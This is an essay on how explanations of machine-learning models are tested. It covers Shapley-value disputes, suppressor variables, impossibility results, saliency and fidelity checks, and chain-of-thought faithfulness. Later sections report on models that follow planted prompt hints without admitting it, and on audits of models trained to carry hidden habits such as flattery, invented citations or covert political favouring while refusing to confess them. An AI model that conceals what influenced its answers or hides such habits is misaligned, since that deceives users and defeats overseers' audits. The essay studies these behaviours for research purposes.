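Suppose a form records the same measurement twice, as *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the model uses only the first entry, so *f* = *x*₁. In all the data, *x*₂ equals *x*₁. For simplicity, both are measured relative to their average, so they average 0.

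The Shapley value of variable *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*)]

Here *n* is the number of variables, the sum runs over every set *T* of variables that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*T*) is the output to expect when only the variables in *T* are known. The formula lets the variables become known one after another, records how much the expected output moves when *i* joins, and averages over all possible orders. With two variables there are only two orders:

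φ₁ = ½[*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*({1,2}) − *v*({2})]

The result depends on how *v* fills in a variable that is not yet known. The observational (or conditional) version uses values that occur together with the known ones. The interventional version draws values from the whole dataset, ignoring the known ones.

| Known | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
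| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | *x*₁ | *x*₁ |
| *x*₂ only | *x*₁ | 0 |
| Both | *x*₁ | *x*₁ |

The two columns differ only in the cell where *x*₂ alone is known. The conditional version puts *x*₁ there, because *x*₂ determines *x*₁ and therefore the output. The formula then gives φ₁ = φ₂ = *x*₁/2 for the conditional version, and φ₁ = *x*₁ and φ₂ = 0 for the interventional one. So the conditional version gives half the credit to *x*₂, which the model does not use.

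Read as a claim about *f*, the conditional attribution gives the predictor *g* = *x*₁/2 + *x*₂/2. This equals *f* on every input where the entries match, so even a million such held-out inputs would reveal no errors. But if someone sets *x*₁ to 1 and *x*₂ to −1, *g* predicts 0 and the model returns 1.

This does not violate the Shapley axiom that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing. The axiom applies to the game, meaning the function *v*, rather than to *f*, and *x*₂ contributes to the conditional game because learning it changes the expected output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a version of this example and explains why it is consistent with the axiom.

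### The dispute over the two versions

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers somebody types into the algorithm. The characteristics may cause one another in complicated ways, but the typed numbers cause the output, and an analyst can set each of them separately. On this view, breaking the link between *x*₁ and *x*₂ is the correct way to find out what each does, and it requires no knowledge of how the world produced them. The inventors of SHAP had proposed the conditional version in 2017 and used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues agreed with using the interventional version but not with justifying it as an approximation. They worried that others would change the software to approximate the conditional version more closely,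 thinking this was an improvement.

Others prefer the conditional version. The usual reference is *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* by Aas, Jullum and Løland. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy of these methods, summarises their objection that the interventional version evaluates the model at points where there are no data, and can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated variables. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions, including that the conditional one needs an additional model of how the variables relate to each other.

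The objection about unvisited points is a good one, but it can't justify the claim that *x*₂ contributed. Whether the model uses *x*₂ depends on how it behaves on inputs where *x*₂ differs from *x*₁. The data contain no such inputs, so any method that answers the question has to go beyond the data. The answer may not matter, though, since an attribution that averages over many strange inputs may mostly describe outputs that nobody will ever receive.

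Chen and colleagues, who say the choice of version depends on the purpose, note that crediting unused variables can be useful. If a lender removes a sensitive characteristic from its model but keeps variables correlated with it, the conditional version can still give the removed characteristic some credit, which can help an auditor see the indirect link.

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) formalize the ban on false credit in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*. An attribution is causally admissible if it gives zero to every variable that could not have changed the outcome in any situation compatible with the observations. Giving zero to every variable would meet this requirement, so they also require the attribution to be non-zero for each variable to which some admissible attribution gives a non-zero value.

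Even an analyst who intervenes must decide which other variables may change. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2024), by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, gives an example in which parental income *P* raises school funding *F*. Apart from noise, funding is 2*P*³ and graduates' starting salary is *F* − *P*². If *P* goes from 0.5 to 1, salary falls by 0.75 when funding is held fixed and rises by 1 when funding is allowed to change with *P*. "Higher parental income lowers the salary" and "higher parental income raises the salary" are both true, each under its own intervention. Loftus and colleagues also trained a random forest on such data. With funding fixed, its predictions rose with parental income, although the true salary fell.

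### Variables that remove noise

In the example of the copied measurement, the false attribution went to a variable that the model ignores. A harder case involves a variable that the model uses but that is unrelated to what it predicts. Let *y* be the quantity to predict and *d* an independent disturbance, with

*x*₁ = *y* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d*

The best model is *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which recovers *y* exactly. But *x*₂ alone is useless for predicting *y*, because *d* is independent of *y*. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model must use a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high for that patient. A reading of 150 where 140 is normal then counts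 the same as a reading of 130 where 120 is normal.

Both versions of the Shapley value give credit to *x*₂. Let *y* and *d* have the same distribution, with average 0. For a linear model, a variable's interventional value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so *x*₂ gets −*d*. In the conditional version, learning *x*₂ first doesn't change the expected output. Learning it after *x*₁ changes the expected output by (*y* − *d*)/2, from *x*₁/2, the best guess from *x*₁ alone, to *y*. Averaging over the two orders gives *x*₂ a value of (*y* − *d*)/4.

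According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to suppressors, and the usual tests of faithfulness give them good scores for doing so. The tests check whether the model gets worse when a variable is deleted. Without *x*₂, the best prediction of *y* is *x*₁/2, and the mean squared error rises from zero to half the variance of *y*, so an attribution to *x*₂ passes. But a doctor who sees "age" marked as important may wrongly conclude that the disease depends on age. An auditor who sees a protected characteristic marked as important may conclude that the model favours one group, when the model is subtracting that characteristic's influence from another variable.

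Haufe and colleagues conclude that the field has been working in the wrong order. Researchers devise an algorithm and call its output an explanation, without first stating a problem that the algorithm could fail to solve. In their view, researchers should start with what a particular user needs to know, turn it into a formal question, and then design a method, prove that it answers the question, and test it on data with known answers. Haufe and colleagues suggest, as a minimum requirement, that an important variable must have a statistical association with the target. They include readable models in this criticism, because someone can see the weights in *x*₁ − *x*₂ and still draw the wrong conclusion.

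An obvious objection is that the attribution to *x*₂ is right about the model. If *x*₂ rises by one unit while *x*₁ stays fixed, the output falls by one. On an interventionist account of causation, that is enough to make *x*₂ a cause of the output. Haufe and colleagues reply that this change can't occur in the world that produced the data, where a shift in *d* moves *x*₁ and *x*₂ together and leaves the output unchanged. They doubt that it makes sense to say the model "bases its decision" on *x*₂.

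Their reply is convincing about advice to patients and about scientific discovery, but the association requirement is too strict as a general rule for explaining models. A badly trained model may rely on a variable unrelated to the target, such as the colour of a file cover. A method that gave the cover zero importance for lack of association would hide this defect from the person checking the model. "The output depends on *x*₂" and "*x*₂ carries information about *y*" are different claims, and in this example only the first is true. The fault lies with an importance score that does not make clear which claim it is meant to support.

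*cc-Shapley* (2026) replaces the observational Shapley value with one that accounts for the causal relations among the variables. In some datasets, this correction cancels or reverses a variable's apparent association. An analyst who doesn't know the causal relations cannot apply it.

### The impossibility theorem

Shapley values share two further properties with Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the output's sensitivity to each variable along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Both methods are complete, meaning that the attributions for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus the baseline or average output. Both are also linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with these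 properties can fail completely at a task people often use them for.

The task is to infer how the model behaves near a given input, for example whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The user sees the attribution and applies any rule they like to choose between the two answers. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering "raise" when that is correct, in the worst case over all the models for which it is correct, and its specificity is the corresponding chance for "lower". The theorem is that

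specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and says "raise" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. "No better than random guessing" refers to this comparison. The claim applies to the worst case and doesn't imply that attributions are uninformative for a typical model.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include functions that bend several times, as neural networks can, so that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't restrict its behaviour further away. Second, the inputs used to compute the average must include some from further away. Four invented models show why these assumptions are enough. Each scores applicants by income band alone, the five bands are equally common, and the applicant in question is in band 3. With only one variable, the attribution is the applicant's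 score minus the average score.

| Model | Scores for bands 1 to 5 | Average | Attribution for band 3 | Effect of moving to band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 40, 50, 60, 0 | 30 | +20 | +10 |
| B | 0, 60, 50, 40, 0 | 30 | +20 | −10 |
| C | 100, 40, 50, 60, 100 | 70 | −20 | +10 |
| D | 100, 60, 50, 40, 100 | 70 | −20 | −10 |

Either effect is possible whether the attribution is +20 or −20, because its sign is determined by the scores in bands 1 and 5, which have no bearing on what a move to band 4 would do.

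None of these attributions is false. The applicant in model A does score 20 points above the average, but it doesn't follow from "income contributed +20" that more income would help. Some predictions are still possible despite the theorem. If the model is known to be linear, one non-zero attribution and the variable's distance from its average give the variable's weight, and so its effect everywhere. For very small changes, the gradient of the output, which is not a complete attribution, gives the direction of the effect. Anyone with access to the model can also move the applicant to band 4 and check the score. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question first, then answering it by running the model repeatedly, which can outperform elaborate attribution methods.

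*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated variables. Attributions add up separate contributions, and some simple functions can't be represented that way. Take a model that outputs 1 if two conditions both hold, and 0 otherwise. Either condition alone gives 0, which suggests that each contributes 0, though together they produce 1. If all four combinations are equally common, even the closest sum of separate terms, called the model's additive projection, is off by a quarter on every input. *Sum-of-Parts* also proposes attributing the output to groups of variables, so that the two conditions could receive credit jointly.

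### Many explanations for the same data

When one measurement copies another, so that *x*₂ equals *x*₁, every formula *wx*₁ + (1 − *w*)*x*₂ gives the same output, whatever the number *w*. No one can tell from records of such inputs which of these formulas a model uses, or which one a developer should prefer. Two banks could therefore train on the same records, reach the same accuracy, and end up with models that respond differently when the entries differ. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account and more evidence of the same kind will not help to choose between them.

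A causal model here is a set of equations that give each variable's value as a function of its causes and random noise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of question about such a model: what tends to occur together, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, data from a lower level underdetermine the answers at a higher one. Several causal models can therefore fit all the observations and still give vastly different predictions about interventions.

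Rerunning a deterministic AI system with one input entry changed is enough to show what it would have output in that particular case, because no hidden noise affects the output. If a model picks its outputs partly at random, the analyst also has to hold the random choices fixed.

### When prediction does separate causes

Predictive accuracy is evidence about causes when the test inputs break the correlations that let a false explanation predict correctly. This has a short proof for the case where the variable in question varies independently of the others.

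Suppose *g* doesn't use *x*₂ and disagrees with *f* on a share ε of inputs, and *x*₂ is independent of the other variables. If we draw an input and replace its *x*₂ with a fresh random value from the same distribution, independence ensures that the altered input has the same distribution as the original, so *g* is wrong about each with probability ε. Since *g* makes the same prediction for both, it must be wrong about at least one whenever the replacement changes *f*'s output. The replacement therefore changes *f*'s output with probability at most 2ε.

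So if an explanation omits *x*₂ and has a true agreement rate of 98%, random changes to *x*₂ alter at most 4% of outputs. If the 98% comes from a test on 1,000 inputs, the true rate could be as low as 93.7%, which raises the limit to 12.6%. By the same argument, an explanation that includes *x*₂ has a probability of at most 2ε of wrongly predicting the effect of replacing *x*₂. Without independence, the proof fails at the step that requires the altered input to have the same distribution as the original. In the copied-measurement example, a predictor that uses only *x*₂ has an ε of zero, yet every change to *x*₁ changes the output.

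When the variables are independent, the dispute about Shapley values also ends, because knowing one variable reveals nothing about the others and the two versions give the same values. Chen and colleagues confirmed this for the model *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). Both versions gave 1, 2 and 3 for independent variables. When the variables were correlated, the conditional version spread the credit among them.

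Real variables are rarely independent, but a tester who can run the model can make one variable independent of the others by shuffling its values among the test inputs. The tester then records the new outputs, though some of the shuffled inputs will be absurd. If shuffling *x*₂ would change 1% of outputs, 300 independent trials are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. Detecting causes that work only in combination takes many more runs, because 20 yes-or-no variables already have over a million combinations of values.

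A tester who can't intervene may still find inputs from a setting where the correlation is different. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) created such a shift deliberately in *Feature salience*. They added a translucent watermark to 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, then trained image classifiers to tell the animals apart. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.92 on held-out pictures with the same proportions, compared with 0.89 for classifiers trained and tested on pictures with the watermark on half of each animal. The AUC of the classifiers trained on the uneven split fell to 0.79 when they were tested on the balanced pictures. The explanation "it recognises the animal and ignores the watermark" implies no such fall, and the ordinary held-out test did not reveal it.

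A shift in the data helps only if it changes the correlation being tested. If the new pictures had come from a different country but the watermark had still been mostly on dogs, the classifiers might have done as well as before. Attribution maps were a poor substitute for the test. Clark and colleagues found that five popular methods marked the watermark as important in all the classifiers, including those trained without any watermarked pictures.

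### Explanations as statements with a probability

All these results concern how to test an explanation that has already been given. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would assign its own explanations a probability of being true. The proposal is part of Yoshua Bengio's work on AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. "Disinterested" means that training never rewards the system for the effects its predictions have on the world.

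The system treats each true-or-false statement as a variable. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements and a fixed body of data. That data would include "the Earth is flat" only as a record that a certain society claimed this in a certain year. The record is true, while the truth of the claim itself is a separate, unobserved variable. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. The aim is for the Predictor to learn what explains people's claims instead of learning to repeat them.

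For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might bear on the answer, much like the steps in a sketch of a proof. The Predictor judges how probable each one is and averages over them. In simplified form, for a question *y*, a context *x* and possible explanations *z*,

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *z*, *x*)

The system can return the statements along with the answer. In the copied-measurement example, the two explanations would be "the model reads the first entry" and "the model reads the second". If the entries always match in the data and neither explanation starts out more probable, each should get a probability of one half, as should each prediction of what happens when the entries differ. One run with different entries would show which explanation and which prediction are right. Matching entries alone would still leave the cause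 undetermined, but the system would report this as a probability near one half, whereas with an ordinary explanation the reader would see only a named cause.

The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a starting assumption and the data. The argument that the Predictor will approach it, and that the posterior will be informative, needs several assumptions:

- The data must keep claims and facts apart correctly. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve, without giving a finished algorithm for it.
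- At least one correct causal model of the world must be among those the system can represent, and the starting assumption must give it some probability.
- As the data grow, they must reveal as much about the true causal model as observable facts could reveal.
- Training must have enough computing power to come close to the posterior. The accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation.
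- Statements about what is true must explain the data more economically than statements about what people say, and the system must carry this distinction over to subjects where it has seen few direct facts.

Bengio and colleagues say that experiments have to validate the last of these conditions. The copied measurement violates the third condition if observers could in principle see differing entries but the data never include any. If no possible observation distinguishes two explanations, as may happen with a person's private intentions, the system can at best report the right degree of uncertainty.

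Even if every assumption held, a probable explanation would not necessarily be faithful, because a statement can be true of the world without being the reason for the Predictor's answer. The design reduces this problem by averaging over the stated explanations to produce the answer and by penalising inconsistent probabilities during training. But a neural network still produces each probability, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could contain beliefs that never appear as statements.

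## Experiments in which the true cause is known in advance

An experimenter who builds the target model, or writes its prompt, can know the right explanation in advance. The experimenter makes a chosen variable, instruction or habit drive the outputs, uses an explanation method to identify the cause, and compares the result with the planted one. If someone built the lender that uses only postcode, they could reject an explanation that cited income without collecting any evidence.

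Planted causes may not resemble natural ones. Experimenters tend to choose causes that have a strong effect and can be described in a sentence, which probably makes them easier to find. Planted causes may also make the model behave oddly in other ways, and a method could then fail for reasons that would not arise in ordinary use.

It also matters whether the known cause is in the model or only in the data. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, trained models on artificial tables with six known relevant variables. They resampled each table 100 times and checked whether the six highest-scoring variables were the right ones. On the table with more examples of the rarer outcome, average SHAP values rarely picked the right six, while Shapley effects and SAGE, two related methods that rate variables over a whole dataset, usually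 did. On the other table, all three methods were right at most occasionally. The test AUC was 1.0 throughout, so these errors could not be detected from predictive performance. But a model can predict well from variables that stand in for the relevant ones, so SHAP may have correctly identified what the model used even when it missed the relevant variables in the table.

In biology, experiments have sometimes already established the true answer, so researchers don't need to plant one. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, applied five explanation methods to models that predict where proteins attach to DNA, and compared the results with binding sites known from experiments. For a protein called CTCF, whose sites are long and distinctive, the stretch of DNA that a method rated highest typically overlapped the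 real site by more than half. For two others, SP1 and TBP, the overlap was usually close to zero. These two bind in regions rich in particular DNA letters, so the models may have learned to recognise the region instead of the site, and an explanation that missed the site could still be faithful to the model. Zhou and colleagues also used an AI model to survey 3,575 genomics papers that used such methods. By its count, 86% of the papers used only one method and most reported just one to three successes, which are easy to find even when a method usually fails.

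### Heat maps that survive a scrambled network

Explanations of image classifiers are often heat maps, which colour each pixel by its supposed importance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, and drew the maps again. A classifier with random weights no longer recognises anything, so a map that explained how it recognised a bird ought to change. The maps from some methods did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method at the time, looked much the same after the researchers had randomised the upper layers.

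A map can look right without depending on the model, because its shapes can come from the image alone. An edge detector colours each pixel according to how much it differs from its neighbours. Given a photograph of a bird on a plain background, it outlines the bird, although it has no connection to any classifier. A viewer who knows that the classifier answered "bird" takes the outline as confirmation. Guided Backpropagation does use the network, but it discards negative signals on the way back to the image, and what remains tends to reproduce the image's strong edges.

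Later work questioned how much the check proves. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the original tasks had confounded the result. If the object is the only thing in the picture worth marking, maps for two different models may both mark it, even when the method does depend on the model. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and strong signals from those layers still tend to dominate, so even a good map should change only partly. They also showed that meaningless noise passes the check easily. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that a map is accurate, though a map that stays the same when the model's behaviour is destroyed is still poor evidence about that behaviour. Someone who controls the model or its data can also deliberately make attribution methods produce misleading results.

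### Fidelity metrics on a transparent model

When researchers don't know the true explanation, they often use a fidelity metric, a formula that scores an explanation by altering the input and measuring how the output changes. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four of these metrics on decision trees, whose workings anyone can read. They trained the trees to estimate a number calculated from how many circles, squares and crosses a generated image contained. A tree reaches its estimate by checking one pixel after another. For each of 2,000 test images, the researchers listed the pixels the tree had checked and weighted them by a standard measure of how well each check sorts the training images. They treated this as a perfect explanation, which a sound metric should give a perfect score.

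| Metric | What it measures | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Whether removing more of the importance changes the output more | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | The same, removing one region at a time | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | How far the output falls as the most important regions are removed first | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
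| Infidelity | The squared gap between the expected and actual change in output | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

None of the metrics gave the explanation a perfect score, and their scores fell short by different amounts. Three of them did worse on textured backgrounds. Such metrics usually "remove" pixels by painting them black, which looks natural on a black background but on a textured one creates images unlike any in the tree's training data. Even with black backgrounds, Infidelity scores ranged from 0 to 481 between images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use.

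The size of the errors is less certain than the table suggests. The list of pixels is correct, but the weights describe how useful each check was across the training images, while the metrics compare them with changes in the output for one image. The weights may therefore cause some of the shortfall. Region Perturbation is roughly an average fall in the output, which may not reach 1 even for a perfect explanation. The experiment also scored only correct explanations. A metric that gave them 0.79 and everything else less would still be useful for ranking. Researchers can test this by damaging a correct explanation in steps and checking whether its score falls.

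### Hints in the prompt

The easiest place to plant a cause of a language model's answer is the prompt. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts towards a particular answer, for example by suggesting it or by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models gave the favoured answer more often and justified it in their written reasoning without mentioning the bias.

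Researchers now usually express the result as an admission rate. In *CRoS* (2026), experimenters keep the questions that the model answers correctly on its own, then ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The admission rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If 30 of 100 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the influence in 12 of them, the rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, so a model whose reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence every time, even when there was none, would score 100%.

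Models vary a lot in how often they admit that a hint influenced their answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They found that reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering, described the hint's influence much more reliably than models such as GPT-4o. But when Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models in 2025, the admission rates were only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, as reported by Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*.

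Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged this influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. The rate was lowest when the hint was an answer attributed to the model earlier in the conversation (35.5%) or the user's stated opinion (53.9%).

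A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. This interpretation may be too strong, because a keyword can appear in a passage that rejects the hint, and a final answer is often too short to cover everything in the reasoning. The overall rate also depends on the classifier, varying by up to 12.9 percentage points across three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers.

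The online post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes Anthropic's report that its newer models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to work. It describes tests that an automated research system from Redwood Research ran on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed them most, and they rarely admitted it. However, the newest commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which could have left out an admission.

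All thirty models were more likely to admit following a wrong hint than a right one, with a median gap of 34 points. Part of this gap comes from how the test works. Experimenters give a right hint only on questions that the model first got wrong, but a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second try without using the hint. The test then counts it as failing to admit a hint it didn't use. When the researchers asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped any that the model got right at least once, the median gap shrank to 19 points. So even when experimenters plant a hint, one changed answer does not prove that the hint caused the change.

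The researchers could not reproduce the 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1. In their runs, it followed wrong hints much less often and seemed to admit it far more often when it did. Some of the difference in admissions probably comes from which AI model judged the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer admissions than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same texts, and the rate it found was close to the published one. Even when experimenters know what they put in the prompt, deciding whether the reasoning admits to using it still takes judgement.

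### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to train models to admit more often that they had used a hint. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the target model's reasoning on a question with a hint and predicts what it would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the target model rewrites its reasoning to be open about the hint, up to ten times, until the monitor predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

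In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model's explanation mentioned her opinion but justified answering "no" by calling the act minor. After training, the explanation stated that people would typically find the act unacceptable, but that the model would adjust its answer to her view. A reader can tell from the second explanation that the model would have answered "yes" if she had not given her opinion.

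To measure the effect, Hase and Potts used the formula

G-mean = √(*share of influenced answers detected* × *share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared*)

A monitor that never reports influence scores zero, even if it is usually right because hints rarely work. A model that reports influence on every answer also scores badly, though it would score well on a plain admission rate. The main reported gain was 35 points. On a dataset of logic questions, the monitor detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with fewer than 3% false alarms.

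The researchers also trained models on ordinary changes to a question, with no hint involved. Another AI model wrote the variants, for instance by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals or by replacing "most" with "least". The monitor then had to predict the target model's answer to the variant from its reasoning on the original. Training raised the monitor's accuracy by about 2 points. This gain is on a different scale from the one with hints, because it is plain accuracy, which started at over 70% on some datasets and had less room to rise. The reasoning also doesn't account for all of the 2 points. On two of four datasets, a monitor that saw only the original answer improved as well, so the target model's answers had become easier to predict even without its reasoning. On the other two, the advantage from reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On MMLU,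 a general-knowledge test, there was no gain.

Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and saw no transfer between them. Training did carry over to new hints that recommended an answer, but much less to hints that warned against one. For the largest model they tested, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on recommendations but only from 53% to 57% on warnings. Admitting to a planted hint may be a fairly narrow skill, and a high score on the hint test is weak evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful when there is no planted hint.

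### Rules and habits trained into the model

Experimenters can also plant a cause in the model's weights, where reading the prompt won't reveal it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to make yes-or-no decisions by its own hidden rule. A car-buying model, for example, sees ten facts about a car, but its rule uses only one to four of them. A third of the copies also learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false rule based on other facts, and a third learned no explanation. An AI predictor then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without its explanations, and had to predict the other 90.

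| What the models learned to state | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it | Correct facts identified without it | Correct facts identified with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% | 60.1% | 80.5% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 64.2% | 56.2% |

(The last two columns give an F1 score, which penalises both missing facts and wrongly named ones.)

True explanations raised accuracy by almost nine points. False ones lowered it by only about two points, which is within the margin of error, because the predictor could still learn a good deal from the ten sample decisions. A predictor with false explanations was 73.1% accurate, about the same as one with no explanations on the truthful models (73.0%). An auditor who saw only the 73.1% figure could not tell that the explanations were false. The harm is clearer in the facts that the predictor identified, but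 checking those requires knowing the real rule.

Zhong and colleagues also gave the predictor readings from inside the models. Gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, raised its accuracy by three to five points whether the models' own explanations were true, false or missing. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. Many of their readings depended on which fact they described, whether or not the rule used that fact.

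Other experiments implant a habit in a model and test whether an investigator can discover it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave each model one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each habit with either sample conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate discreet replies or by also penalising confessions. The combinations produced 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each one using various tools and made ten guesses about its habit, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

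Success depended heavily on the training method. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and imitated discreet replies, but 22.2% for those that learned from conversations and were penalised for confessing. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but lowered it by 3.8 points on the harder one. A researcher who tested only the easier models would therefore have recommended tools that reduce success on the harder ones.

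*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of training habits into small models. (A "model organism", a term borrowed from biology, is a model with an implanted habit.) The three habits were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. Some methods may produce stronger habits, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each habit appeared at similar rates. How easily the tools could find the habit still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one habit to another. Reshuffling the training data for the cake habit made little difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

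The largest drop came from teaching the habit indirectly. Szablewski and colleagues had models with a habit write ordinary replies, then trained new models of a different type on those replies. An AI investigator examined both groups using an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the new ones, although the habit was about equally strong in both. One possible reason is that the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves traces inside the model, and the new models never saw those texts.

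These results fit the suspicion that planted causes are unusually easy to find, but planting can also make them harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models from both *Pando* and *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that some training methods had damaged them. Two models both expressed the cake habit at a rate of 71%, but one of them repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. Across 19 of these models, the logit lens, a simple tool that translates internal activity into words, worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The damage may therefore explain part of a tool's failure.

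Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by blending the trained weights with the original ones:

*new weights* = (1 − *q*) × *original weights* + *q* × *trained weights*

The habit is at full strength when *q* is 1 and gone when *q* is 0. Experimenters look for a value in between that keeps the habit and restores the model's other abilities. This makes the model more like an ordinary one, but the habit still comes from a short, deliberate course of training, so a tool that finds implanted habits may not help with behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues admit they don't know which of their combinations of training methods best matches how hard future models will be to audit.

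## Rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanation

Most target models have no planted cause, so testers can't check an explanation against a known answer, but they can measure how much of the model's behaviour a predictor can reproduce from the explanation. But a person or a large language model may predict well from their own knowledge of loans or illnesses, regardless of the explanation. Some researchers have therefore used predictors that add as little knowledge of their own as possible, such as a small trained model, a search for similar cases, or a simple sum.

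### Students that learn from explanations

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of the test in *Evaluating Explanations*. They trained student models to reproduce the labels of a teacher model, which labels film reviews as positive or negative. For each training review, some students also saw the 10% of words that an attribution method rated most important. No student saw explanations during testing, so an explanation could help only through what the student had learned from it.

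A student built on the language model BERT and trained on 1,000 reviews without explanations agreed with the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. Adding highlights based on the teacher's attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word, raised this to 93.9%. Highlights from Integrated Gradients raised it to 92.6%, and those from LIME made no real difference (91.3%).

Withholding explanations during the test keeps them from revealing the label. For example, an explanation could highlight the first few words of a review whenever the label is positive and the next few whenever it is negative. These highlights don't explain the label, but anyone who saw them during the test could infer it from their position. When Pruthi and colleagues trained the BERT student on such highlights, its agreement fell to 82.8%.

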